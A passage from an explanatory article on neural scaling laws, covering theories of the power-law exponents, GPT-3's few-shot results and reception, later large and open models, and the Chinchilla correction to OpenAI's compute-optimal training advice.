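| Images, 16 × 16 pixels | 2.64 | 0.16 | about 75 times | C^0.75 |
| Images, 32 × 32 pixels | 2.21 | 0.10 | about 1,000 times | C^0.65 |
| Video | 0.95 | 0.14 | about 140 times | C^0.71 |
| Mathematics, including problems harder than in training | 0.14 | 0.17 | about 60 times | C^0.69 |
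| Language | none found | 0.048 | about 2 million times (whole loss) | C^0.73 |

The exponents for loss varied a lot, even between different resolutions of the same images, but the optimal model size grew with compute at nearly the same rate in every domain. This surprised the researchers. The rate they estimated for language later proved too high, so the agreement may be partly due to their using the same method in every domain.

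Henighan and colleagues interpret the loss above the floor as the distance between the model's probabilities and the true ones. On this reading, models with a billion parameters predicted images of only 8 × 8 pixels almost perfectly. When the team fine-tuned its 32 × 32 image models to name the object in a picture, larger models kept making fewer mistakes, following a power law, even where the loss for predicting images had almost levelled off at the floor.

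The researchers tested models on mathematics problems harder than any in training. Larger models did better, but only because they were better at the kinds of problem they had trained on. Models of different sizes that had the same loss on the training problems did about equally well on the harder ones. The published trend omits two types of probability problem on which larger models had higher accuracy but a worse loss than some smaller ones.

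The scaling laws for compute and data also conflicted for images. The team suggested that the best balance between model size and data might eventually change, and noted that changing one exponent by 5% greatly shifted the point where the two laws cross.

### What a theory has to explain

Power laws fitted the results of almost everything OpenAI tried, but nobody knew why. Kaplan and colleagues called the scaling relations with model size and compute "especially mysterious" and warned that without a theory it was hard to tell when to trust them. A theory could show how far a trend should extend, and whether a better design or dataset could make it steeper.

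Even the exponents that a theory should explain are in doubt, because the 2020 fits for language models left out the floor, the loss that remains however far a model is scaled up. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) show in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* that this omission can make an exponent look less than half its real size. When they refit the data from Pythia, a public family of language models, adding the floor nearly doubled the exponent for parameters.

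Loss curves with and without a floor can look alike over a wide range of compute. Suppose two curves start at a loss of 2.70. One has no floor and an exponent of 0.050, and it falls to 2.41 with ten times the compute and 2.14 with a hundred times. The other has a floor of 1.7 and an exponent of one sixth, and it falls to 2.38 and 2.16. With ten thousand times the compute, however, the first reaches 1.70 and the second 1.92. Good fits over a limited range therefore cannot show which curve will correctly forecast a much larger run.

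### Explanations from the structure of the data

Most theories trace the power law in the loss to some regularity in the data. Henighan and colleagues cite one by Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan, which relates the exponent to the inverse of the data's dimension, the number of independent ways examples can vary. In a simple illustration, a network bases its prediction for a new example on the nearest training examples, so its error depends on the gaps between them. Ten times as many examples make the gaps ten times smaller along a line, but only 11% smaller in a space of 20 dimensions. The theory would explain why exponents are small, and researchers can test it by measuring a dataset's dimension. It is harder to apply to text because, as Barkeshli and colleagues point out, sequences of separate tokens have no obvious dimension.

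Another theory assumes that a model learns separate facts and skills, the most common ones first. Suppose the k-th most common skill appears with frequency proportional to k^−(1+a). Once a model has learned the n most common skills, the combined frequency of all the others is roughly proportional to n^−a. If a is 0.1, learning ten times as many skills removes about a fifth of the remaining errors. Word frequencies follow a power law, known as Zipf's law, so it is plausible that skill frequencies do too. But predicting the exponent requires a list of the skills and their frequencies, and there is no agreed way to count skills.

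*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) avoids this difficulty by using two measurable quantities. The first is how quickly uncertainty about the next token falls toward its minimum as the model uses more of the preceding text. The gap shrinks as n^−γ, where n is the number of preceding tokens. The second is how quickly the statistical link between two tokens weakens as the distance n between them grows, which follows n^−β.

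In a sample of P tokens, random noise in the measured links is about P^−1/2. A link at distance n is detectable only if n^−β is larger than this noise, so the model can use context up to a distance of about P^(1/(2β)). If the model quickly learns to use everything within that distance, its excess loss is the uncertainty that remains at that distance, which scales as n^−γ. Substituting the distance for n gives an excess loss that falls as P^(−γ/(2β)).

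For TinyStories, a collection of simple machine-written tales, γ was 0.325 and β was 0.88, which predicts a data exponent of 0.185. The predicted exponent for a set of Wikipedia articles was 0.141. The researchers then trained small Transformers on both collections, and the measured curves matched the predictions within the margins of error over most of the range. The predictions had no constants that could be adjusted to improve the match, which makes this an unusually strict test. One weakness is that γ itself comes from the losses of trained models, although very different kinds of model gave similar values. The tests also reached only a few tens of tokens back, while current models handle contexts of 100,000 tokens or more.

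### Explanations from the network and its training

Liu and Gore, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, attribute the exponents mainly to how Transformers work. A model has to represent far more features (such as topics, grammatical roles or names) than its layers have dimensions. If each feature is a direction in a space of m dimensions, where m is the layer width, only m of them can be at right angles to each other, so the rest overlap and interfere. In *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, Liu calls this by its standard name, superposition. The average squared overlap between two random directions is 1/m, so doubling the width halves the interference, and this part of the loss falls as 1/m. The layers make similar small corrections whose errors average out, so another part of the loss falls as 1/depth.

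The remaining part of their formula comes from training time. A Transformer uses a function called softmax to turn scores into probabilities. As the probabilities become more sharply peaked, the signal that drives learning gets weaker, and Liu and Gore derive a loss that falls as the inverse cube root of training time. The rate of improvement is proportional to the fourth power of the remaining excess loss, so halving the excess makes progress 16 times slower. In a single pass through the data, more training time means more text, so the exponent for data is also one third. With the best shape, the exponent for parameters is one third too, and the exponent for compute is one sixth, so halving the excess loss takes 64 times the compute. That is still a large increase, but far smaller than the million-fold increase needed to halve the whole loss under OpenAI's law.

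The predictions agree fairly well with losses from three families of models. The evidence is strongest for training time, because fits that left the exponent free gave values from 0.31 to 0.37. It is weaker for width and depth, and Liu and Gore present the theory as a hypothesis that needs more checking. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) traces the cube-root law to the attention heads, the parts of a Transformer that compare positions in a text. The scores in some heads grew as a power law with an exponent close to one third.

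Barkeshli and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that a model's loss can follow a power law even when its training data contain none. They linked about 8,000 points with 50,000 random connections and generated sequences by moving randomly between connected points. Most points had a similar number of connections, and the influence of earlier steps decayed exponentially, so the sequences contained no power law. The losses of small Transformers trained to predict the next point still followed power laws, with exponents averaging 1.03 for parameters and 0.75 for data. Power laws fitted the losses much better than exponential curves did.

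The data did affect the exponents. When the team moved from sequences that preserved only the frequencies of word pairs to text written by small Transformers, and then to real text, the exponent for parameters fell from 0.98 to about 0.5. The loss can thus follow a power law without power laws in the data, but they may still help set its slope. The researchers also suggest that power laws could develop inside the network during training, even when the data contain none.

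### Tests and open questions

Experiments could distinguish Cagnetta's theory from Liu and Gore's. If the statistics of a language set the exponent for data, as Cagnetta's theory holds, training the same network on a different collection of text should change the slope of the curve. If the exponent is fixed at one third, as Liu and Gore's theory holds, only the curve's height should change. Cagnetta's two collections did give different slopes, both well below one third. Liu and Gore reply that such values describe early training, when the model's predictions are still spread over many tokens, and that the steeper law applies later. Longer runs on several collections could test this if researchers predict in advance when the change will occur.

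The power law may be only a convenient approximation. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) warns that it may be an artifact of considering too few alternative functional forms. Barkeshli and colleagues found that their fitted exponents changed with the range of points they included, even for well-known published data. They add that better tuning might help small models more than large ones, and could in principle remove the power law for model size.

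No theory yet predicts the constants that multiply the power laws, although developers depend on them when they plan a training run. In Liu and Gore's formula, the best number of tokens per parameter is the cube of the ratio between the constants for data and model size, so a 10% error in that ratio changes the recommended number by about a third.

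## GPT-3 and the turn to larger models

OpenAI acted on its scaling laws long before anyone could explain why they held. In May 2020, four months after publishing them, it announced GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters. The largest comparable model at the time, Microsoft's Turing-NLG, had 17 billion, and OpenAI's own GPT-2 had 1.5 billion.

### From GPT-2 to GPT-3

OpenAI trained GPT-2, which dates from February 2019, only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text (*Better language models and their implications*, 2019). *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) showed that it could also attempt tasks it had not been trained for. On CoQA, a test of answering questions about a passage, GPT-2 scored 55 out of 100 without using the test's 127,000 training examples, matching or beating three of the four systems it was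 compared with. It was weak on other tasks, and answered only 4% of the questions in the Natural Questions collection correctly.

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) kept this design almost unchanged for GPT-3, which they described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. The main difference in the network, apart from its larger size, was that every other layer compared each position only with nearby ones, which saves computation. They also trained it on more varied text. Most of the text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which they filtered from 45 terabytes to 570 gigabytes by keeping pages that resembled better sources. They added books, Wikipedia and pages that Reddit users had linked to. Training went through Wikipedia 3.4 times but covered less than half of the filtered Common Crawl.

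GPT-3 has 174.6 billion parameters, to be exact, and trained on 300 billion tokens, so

C ≈ 6ND = 6 × 1.746 × 10¹¹ × 3 × 10¹¹ ≈ 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP.

Training GPT-3 would take a single V100 chip about 265 years at 30% of its peak speed, and a thousand of them about 97 days. In *The scaling hypothesis*, Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist who followed the field closely, estimated the cost at around $5 million. A bug had left some benchmark questions in the training text, but Brown and colleagues decided they could not afford to train the model again, so they instead compared its scores on questions that did and did not overlap with the training text. They found little difference on most tests.

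The model had only 1.7 training tokens per parameter, which was far too few, because OpenAI had followed its own recipe of 2020.

### What the larger model could do

Brown and colleagues trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens each. The trend line for loss was L = 2.57 × C^(−0.048), where C is compute in petaflop-days, which gives a loss of about 1.73 for GPT-3. The measured losses stayed very close to the trend over two more orders of magnitude of compute than the earlier study had covered, a large-scale test that Baidu's researchers had never run.

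The loss curve did not show which tasks the model could do well. Before GPT-3, a developer who wanted a language model to do a particular task usually fine-tuned it on thousands of labelled examples. Brown and colleagues instead kept the model's parameters fixed and put a few examples in the prompt, the text that the model has to continue. To get a translation, a user can type several English sentences, each followed by its French version, and then a new English sentence. The model continues the pattern by supplying the French. This is called few-shot learning, or one-shot with a single example and zero-shot with only an instruction. GPT-3's prompt had room for 2,048 tokens, typically enough for 10 to 100 examples.

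The table gives few-shot accuracy by model size on three tasks. The analogies come from the SAT, an American college entrance exam, and guessing scores 20%. In ANLI, the model has to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither, so guessing scores about 33%.

| Parameters | Two-digit addition | SAT analogies | ANLI, first round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.0% | 30.5% | 32.1% |
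| 350 million | 4.1% | 40.4% | 32.5% |
| 760 million | 3.5% | 42.8% | 30.9% |
| 1.3 billion | 4.5% | 40.6% | 32.5% |
| 2.7 billion | 8.9% | 48.4% | 33.5% |
| 6.7 billion | 11.9% | 51.9% | 33.1% |
| 13 billion | 55.5% | 53.5% | 33.3% |
| 175 billion | 100% | 65.2% | 36.8% |

Scores on analogies improved fairly steadily, and the largest model beat the average college applicant, who got 57%. ANLI scores hardly changed. Addition scores stayed near zero through several doublings and then rose sharply, a pattern researchers would argue about for years. No one could have predicted the last row from only the loss curve and the scores of the six smallest models.

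GPT-3 also added three-digit numbers correctly 80% of the time, but five-digit numbers only about 10% of the time. To check whether it had memorised the answers, the researchers searched the training text for their 2,000 three-digit addition problems and found 17 of them. Its mistakes were often ones a pupil might make, such as not carrying a one.

GPT-3 scored 71.2% on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, without looking anything up. A fine-tuned system that could search 21 million documents had scored 68.0%. About 80 people per model also tried to tell short machine-written news stories from real ones. They were right 76% of the time with the smallest model's stories and 52% of the time with GPT-3's, while guessing would give 50%.

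GPT-3 also failed at some tasks that look easy. It did no better than chance at deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. It almost never restored a word spelled backwards, perhaps because it processes text as tokens rather than letters. On reading comprehension questions from English exams in Chinese schools, it got 47% right, compared with 90% for the best fine-tuned system. It had trouble with questions such as whether cheese melts in the fridge, and its longer texts tended to repeat or contradict themselves.

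Brown and colleagues were unsure whether GPT-3 really learned new tasks from the prompt or only recognised tasks it had met in training. The answer probably varies by task. The ability to translate must come from training, because a page of examples is too short to teach a language. But when they inserted random symbols between the letters of a word and asked for the original, GPT-3 succeeded 67% of the time with a hundred examples in the prompt and almost never without any. Such puzzles are probably rare on the web, so the model seems to have learned this task at least partly from the examples.

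### Why GPT-3 changed minds

In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, written two years later, Branwen recalls that most people who reacted to the GPT-3 paper at first found it disappointing, since a model more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2 had brought only moderate gains on benchmarks. Half a year later the paper had won a best-paper award, and researchers were saying they had expected the result all along. The paper had not changed, but by then many people had seen the model or tried it through OpenAI's online service. Branwen thought the benchmarks missed much of what was new, such as the model's ability to write jokes or mostly working JavaScript tutorials on request.

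Baidu's curves came from a separate network for each task, whereas GPT-3 was a single network, trained on unlabelled text, that handled dozens of tasks. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that participants in a workshop of researchers from several fields found it remarkable that such abilities came merely from more parameters and data.

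GPT-3's results also countered a recent argument that scaling was yielding diminishing returns. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, doubling the size of the best model had gained only 1.5 percentage points, and some researchers concluded that much bigger models were not the way forward. GPT-3 raised the record from 68% to 76% without examples in the prompt and to 86% with them. The examples helped partly by making it clear that the answer had to be a single word, but only larger models benefited, and the smallest model's score fell by almost 20 points.

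### The scaling hypothesis

Branwen took these results as strong support for the scaling hypothesis, and argued in an essay of that name that larger networks develop more sophisticated behaviour because that is the easiest way to do well on enough varied data.

Branwen's argument about language models starts from what a model must learn to lower its loss, which he measures in bits per character of text. An untrained model needs 8 bits. Learning which letters are common brings this down to about 5, and learning to spell brings it to 3 or 4. At about 2 bits, the sentences begin to make sense. The remaining errors are rare but hard to fix. A model that always gets "she" right in "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things" beats one that guesses between "he" and "she" by less than 0.02 bits per character. Keeping track of who is alive in a story lowers the loss by even less.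 People achieve about 0.7 bits. Branwen argues that a model would have to handle everything a human reader does, including causes, motives and logic, to reach that level, so the last small reductions in loss are the most valuable.

At first, a model can lower its loss more easily by memorising sums. But no model can store every sum that might occur in a huge collection of text, so at some point a general method of adding becomes more efficient. This is a plausible explanation of the arithmetic results, though neither the essay nor the GPT-3 paper reports any analysis of the network's internals to confirm it.

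The argument makes a good case for what a near-perfect predictor of text would have to be able to do, but a weaker one that training would ever produce such a predictor. Branwen admitted to having long found it unconvincing for this reason. The text might run out first, or a model might keep absorbing facts without learning to reason. Branwen had also expected the curves to bend before 100 billion parameters. GPT-3 showed that they had not, which made the hypothesis more likely without proving it. By Branwen's account, nobody had quantitatively predicted which abilities would appear at which size.

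### Imitation and understanding

Many critics argued that GPT-3 only imitated the surface of language. In August 2020 Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, longstanding critics of deep learning, gave it a story about someone who adds a little grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. In GPT-3's continuation, the person was dead. In 2021 the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two co-authors called such systems "stochastic parrots", arguing that they string words together by probability, without reference to meaning.

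Some who knew the models well also expected little from further growth. The LessWrong post *larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]* predicted that bigger models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not. It expected their text to sound more like abstract reasoning, but expected little to result from this.

These objections have been poor forecasts. Later models easily answer questions about juice and cheese. The gold medals that language models won at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 are hard to reconcile with the view that they only sound as if they reason, because a proof that merely resembles a correct one earns few marks. However, the critics were right about much of what GPT-3 did, and its successors still sometimes state falsehoods fluently. If "understanding" means having experience of the things that words refer to, test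 scores can't show whether a model understands, but the objection then no longer predicts what a model can't do.

Brown and colleagues expected that predicting text would eventually hit limits. They suggested learning goals from people, fine-tuning with reinforcement learning and adding images. Developers have since done all three, so the success of later models is only partial evidence for the scaling hypothesis.

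### The race for size

By late October 2020, five months after the GPT-3 paper, no other dense model (one that uses all its parameters for every token) had passed Turing-NLG's 17 billion parameters. Branwen attributed this to a lack of belief in scaling. Google and DeepMind had the chips and the money, but in Branwen's view Google's researchers wanted results that would soon be useful in products, while DeepMind expected to build intelligence piece by piece, with new algorithms for each piece. OpenAI had less to lose by betting on scale. Branwen also thought an arms race was unlikely, but this proved wrong within about a year.

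| Model | Developer and date | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Compute (6ND) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI, May 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia, October 2021 | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 | 8.6 × 10²³ |
| Gopher | DeepMind, December 2021 | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| PaLM | Google, April 2022 | 540 billion | 780 billion | 1.4 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

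The new models were better than GPT-3 on most tests. PaLM, for example, beat the few-shot scores of earlier large models on 28 of 29 English tasks. Like GPT-3, though, they all had too little training data for their size. Megatron-Turing NLG had three times as many parameters as GPT-3 but was trained on less text.

Larger general models also made some specialised research pointless. Branwen gives the example of text style transfer, the rewriting of a passage in another style, which a general model could now do on request. Automated search for better network designs also lost its purpose, because enlarging a standard network turned out to be a better use of compute. The blog New Savanna quotes a vision researcher who had spent months at Oxford building clever assumptions into networks, until a simple system with far more pretraining outperformed them in early 2021. The researcher walked around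 a park in shock for an afternoon and came back convinced of scaling. In 2022, however, Branwen still described scaling as a minority view among researchers.

The work was also moving to large teams with wealthy backers. The GPT-2 paper had six authors, while the GPT-3 paper had 31. One participant in the workshop on large language models compared training such a model to running a particle accelerator, because it needs separate groups for the machines, the algorithms and the testing. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and later built it a supercomputer that was among the five most powerful in the world, according to the technology blog TechTalks. Dario Amodei, who had led the GPT-3 research, left OpenAI with several of his co-authors, including Tom Brown and Jared Kaplan, and founded Anthropic in 2021. The company raised about $700 million in roughly its first year and a half,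 much of it to pay for computing.

### Access by paid interface

OpenAI at first withheld the full GPT-2 because it feared misuse, but published it nine months later. It never published the parameters of GPT-3. In June 2020 it offered an API (application programming interface), through which a customer's program sends text to OpenAI's computers and receives the model's continuation. The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) reported that the service would begin as a free two-month trial for selected users.

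OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for not releasing the model: selling access through an API would help pay for its research, few organisations could run such a large model themselves, and the company could cut off an abusive customer but could not recall a published file. The second reason was sound, since at two bytes per parameter GPT-3 takes up 350 gigabytes, enough to fill eleven V100 chips with 32 gigabytes of memory each. The API let customers use the model without paying for that hardware themselves, and OpenAI's Greg Brockman told Fortune (2020) that they would need "no machine learning expertise".

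This widened access for small companies, which could build products on a model that had cost millions of dollars to train and pay only for what they used. But OpenAI decided who could join and reviewed each product before it went live. It also kept upgrading the models, so researchers might not be able to repeat an experiment later. Tens of thousands of people applied to its programme for academics, which at first admitted very few. Those admitted could study the model's output but not its parameters. In September, OpenAI (2020) announced that it had also licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for Microsoft's own products.

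Google and DeepMind initially gave outsiders even less access. In 2022 Branwen thought the gap between the best AI and the AI most people used was wider than it had been for a long time, and predicted that big companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their strongest models directly. This forecast turned out to be wrong after OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, because its popularity pushed competitors to open their own models to the public.

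### The open alternatives

Three groups tried to build large models that outsiders could download.

| Model | Who provided the computing | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (6ND) | Who could have the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B, February 2022 | CoreWeave, a cloud company | 20 billion | about 470 billion | 6 × 10²² | anyone |
| OPT-175B, May 2022 | Meta | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10²³ | approved researchers |
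| BLOOM, July 2022 | the French state | 176 billion | 366 billion | 3.9 × 10²³ | anyone, with limits on use |

EleutherAI began in July 2020 as a group of volunteers on the chat service Discord who wanted to reproduce GPT-3. They built and published the Pile, a training dataset of about 800 gigabytes, but they relied on donated computing, which limited the size of their models. Their 6-billion-parameter model, GPT-J, was trained on chips lent by Google and performed about as well as the GPT-3 model of similar size. Their GPT-NeoX-20B was the largest freely available model of its kind when it came out, but it was trained with about a fifth of GPT-3's compute and was clearly weaker overall than the full GPT-3.

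Meta could afford to train a model as large as GPT-3. It trained OPT-175B on 992 Nvidia A100 chips and published the engineers' logbook, which records weeks of machine crashes and at least 35 manual restarts. Papers rarely report such problems, which help explain why GPT-3 was hard to copy even with enough money. In Meta's tests, OPT-175B performed about as well as GPT-3 on average when given no examples, and somewhat worse when given a few. Smaller versions were free to download, but researchers had to apply for access to the largest and could not use it commercially.

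BLOOM came from BigScience, a collaboration of more than a thousand researchers coordinated by the company Hugging Face. A French public grant worth about €3 million gave them several months on the Jean Zay supercomputer near Paris. They trained the model on 46 human languages and 13 programming languages, and openly discussed what text to include, a decision that companies had made in private. In English-language tests at Stanford in late 2022, OPT-175B scored about the same as the original GPT-3, and BLOOM scored somewhat lower, which is unsurprising given that only about a third of its training text was English.

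BLOOM and OPT-175B gave outsiders models of GPT-3's size that they could inspect and modify, which OpenAI did not offer. Training such a model was still expensive. Each needed at least as much compute as GPT-3, and only a very large company and a national government had supplied it. Both models were released two years after GPT-3, when PaLM had already used six to eight times as much compute.

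## Chinchilla and the correction of the first scaling laws

The large models that followed GPT-3, including DeepMind's Gopher, had grown much faster than their training data. In March 2022, DeepMind researchers reported in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud et al., 2022) that Gopher was about four times too large for the compute it had used. They trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and concluded that developers should increase model size and data at the same rate.

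The practical difference from OpenAI's advice is large. Suppose a developer trains a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens, then gets 100 times as much compute. Under OpenAI's 2020 law, the next model should have 29 times the parameters (100^0.73) and 3.5 times the tokens (100^0.27), or 29 billion parameters and 69 billion tokens. Under DeepMind's law, both should grow about tenfold, to 10 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens.

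### Three estimates of the best split

The DeepMind team estimated in three ways how the best N and D grow with compute. In the first, they took model sizes from 70 million to 10 billion parameters and trained each size four times, for different lengths. At each of 1,500 levels of compute, they found the run with the lowest loss and noted its model size and how many tokens it had processed by then. They then fitted power laws to these values. They varied the length of the runs because developers usually lower the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters, gradually over a run. A long run stopped halfway, with the rate still high, therefore does worse than a run planned to be short. All the lowest-loss points came from the last 15% of a run.

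The second method holds compute fixed and varies model size. The team chose nine compute budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOP and, for each, trained models of many sizes on as many tokens as the budget allowed. The smallest models had too few parameters and the largest were trained on too little text, so plotting loss against size gave a U-shaped curve for each budget. The researchers fitted a parabola to each curve, took its lowest point as the best model size for that budget, and fitted a power law to the nine results.

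The third method was to fit the constants in a formula for the loss to the final losses of all the runs.

| Method | Best model size grows as | Best amount of text grows as | Tokens for 175 billion parameters | Tokens for 1 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Best point on the training curves | C^0.50 | C^0.50 | 3.7 trillion | 21.2 trillion |
| 2. Valleys at fixed compute | C^0.49 | C^0.51 | 4.3 trillion | 26.5 trillion |
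| 3. Fitted formula | C^0.46 | C^0.54 | 12.0 trillion | 94.1 trillion |

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters but was trained on 0.3 trillion tokens, far too few by any of these estimates. The first two methods agree on roughly 20 tokens per parameter, which became the standard rule of thumb. The third method's exponents differ only slightly, but its estimate for a trillion-parameter model is more than four times as much text as the first method's. The gap came from a mistake in the fitting, discovered two years after Hoffmann and colleagues had attributed it to a slight bend in their data.

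### The formula and its optimum

The formula in the third method is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

and the published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. E is the loss of an ideal predictor, the floor that OpenAI's language fits had left out. The second term is the penalty for having only N parameters, and the third is the penalty for training on only D tokens.

To find the best split, fix the compute at C = 6ND, so that D = C/(6N), and put this into the formula:

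L = E + A·N^(−α) + B·(6N/C)^β.

The loss is lowest where its derivative with respect to N is zero. Multiplied by N, that condition is

αA/N^α = βB/D^β.

In words, a model that is 1% larger has to make do with 1% less text. The larger size lowers the second term by α percent of its value, and the missing text raises the third by β percent of its value. At the optimum the gain and the cost are equal. Solving for N and D gives

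N = G·(C/6)^(β/(α+β)), D = (1/G)·(C/6)^(α/(α+β)), with G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)).

If α and β are equal, both exponents are one half, and the best ratio of tokens to parameters is the same at every scale. If β is smaller than α, as in the published fit, the best ratio rises with compute, which is why the third method gives such high estimates of the text needed for very large models.

### Chinchilla against Gopher

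The three methods put the best model size for Gopher's compute budget at between 40 and 70 billion parameters. DeepMind tested this by training Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla has 80 layers like Gopher but half the width, which makes it a quarter of the size. By the 6ND rule, Chinchilla used 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP and Gopher 5.0 × 10²³, which DeepMind treated as the same budget. The prediction was a large extrapolation, since Chinchilla used nearly 200 times the compute of the largest budget in the second method.

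| Test | Gopher (280 billion) | Chinchilla (70 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench, average of 62 varied tasks | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| RACE-h, reading comprehension | 71.6% | 82.3% |
| TriviaQA, no examples in the prompt | 52.8% | 67.0% |
| LAMBADA, last word of a passage | 74.5% | 77.4% |
| PIQA, physical common sense | 81.8% | 81.8% |

Chinchilla outperformed Gopher in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and did worse in four, including college mathematics and formal logic. It also did better than the much larger Megatron-Turing NLG on most of the tests the two shared. Running Chinchilla takes a quarter as much computation per token as running Gopher and, at two bytes per parameter, 140 gigabytes of memory instead of 560.

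The comparison is imperfect. Chinchilla used a better optimiser and a slightly different vocabulary, and it was trained on more than four times as much text, which may have included more of the test passages. Hoffmann and colleagues gave less weight to tests of plain text prediction for this reason. They also had only two large runs to compare. Still, a lead of 7 to 14 points on so many different tests is hard to attribute to the optimiser.

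### Why OpenAI's advice was wrong

DeepMind attributed its disagreement with OpenAI to the learning rate schedule. OpenAI had used one schedule, designed for about 130 billion tokens, for all its runs and had measured losses partway through, while the learning rate was still high. This made short training look worse than it was. Two later studies found that this plausible explanation accounts for little of the disagreement.

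Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attributed the discrepancy to OpenAI's decision to leave the embedding table out of the parameter count, combined with the small size of its models. From the designs of DeepMind's models, they estimated that a network with N other parameters has about N + 47,491·N^(1/3) in total. The table doubles the total when N is 10 million but adds only 5% when N is a billion. Between those sizes, the count without the table grows a hundredfold, while the full count grows only about fiftyfold. Leaving out the table therefore makes model size seem to grow faster with compute than it does.

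To check this, they generated artificial training curves from DeepMind's formula for models in OpenAI's size range and analysed them as OpenAI had done. The exponent for model size came out at 0.74 to 0.78, close to OpenAI's 0.73, although the formula's exponent is near 0.5. They then trained five tiny networks and got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted the embedding table and 0.74 when they left it out. Barkeshli and colleagues reproduced the disagreement with Transformers of only two layers.

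In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), Porian, Wortsman and colleagues recreated OpenAI's experiment with models of 5 to 901 million parameters and corrected one thing at a time. This took over 900 training runs on two collections of web text. They started from 0.88, the exponent OpenAI had measured before adjusting it for batch size.

| Set-up | Exponent, OpenWebText2 | Exponent, RefinedWeb |
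|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's method | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Count the last layer's computation | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warm-up | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Match the learning-rate schedule to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tune each model size separately, with a constant learning rate | 0.52 | 0.50 |

OpenAI's count of computation left out the embedding table and the last layer, which turns the network's output into a score for every token in the vocabulary. This understated the computation by about 10% in the larger models and 90% in the smallest. OpenAI also gave every model the same warm-up, the period at the start of training when the learning rate climbs from near zero. It lasted about 1.6 billion tokens, which was as long as the whole of training should have been for some small models. These models had to be trained on extra text to get past the warm-up, so the need for text appeared to grow more slowly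 as models got larger. Finally, the fixed batch of half a million tokens left small models with only a few hundred updates.

The fourth row tests DeepMind's explanation, and the exponent barely changes. The last row uses no learning rate decay and still gives DeepMind's result. Decay reduces the loss, as Hoffmann and colleagues had said, but it hardly affects the best split of compute between model size and training data.

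All of these errors shrink as models grow, because the last layer becomes negligible, the warm-up becomes short relative to the run, and tuning matters less. They therefore distorted the results for OpenAI's small models much more than for its large ones, which changed the slope of the line fitted to them. With the errors corrected, Porian and colleagues used runs with about 1/20,000 of Chinchilla's compute to predict the best model size for its full compute, and came within 15% of Chinchilla's actual size. A full experiment of this kind with a constant learning rate took 1.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or about seven weeks on a single V100 at 30% of its peak speed, plus slightly more for the tuning. A university that could never train Chinchilla can afford such an experiment.

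### The mistake in DeepMind's third method

DeepMind did not publish the losses behind its formula. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered many of them from a chart in the paper, by reading the position of each dot for size and compute and its colour for loss. They fitted the same formula to 240 of these points and got

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658.

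With these constants the best ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter, as in the first two methods. DeepMind's constants had implied about 70, which was odd because DeepMind had trained Chinchilla with 20. The published margins of error were also suspiciously narrow, since an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent would have required some 600,000 training runs and DeepMind had fewer than 500.

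The DeepMind researchers confirmed that their fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them. This made the numbers small enough to meet the program's stopping condition. The paper also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which makes the data term 13% too large for 100 billion tokens. Epoch AI's *Chinchilla scaling*, a summary of the work, warned that many results based on the old constants might need revision, including some of Epoch AI's own.

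Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, noticed that the parameter counts in DeepMind's paper differ from the standard formula for all 50 model designs, by up to 15%. They repeated the fit with different counts, and the main recommendation held up, with the best ratio of training tokens to parameters staying near 20. They then altered the counts deliberately. Multiplying them all by the same factor changed the ratio but kept it constant across compute budgets, while adding the same number to every count made the ratio drift with scale. Leaving out an embedding table is roughly this second kind of error.

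### Equally good fits, different forecasts

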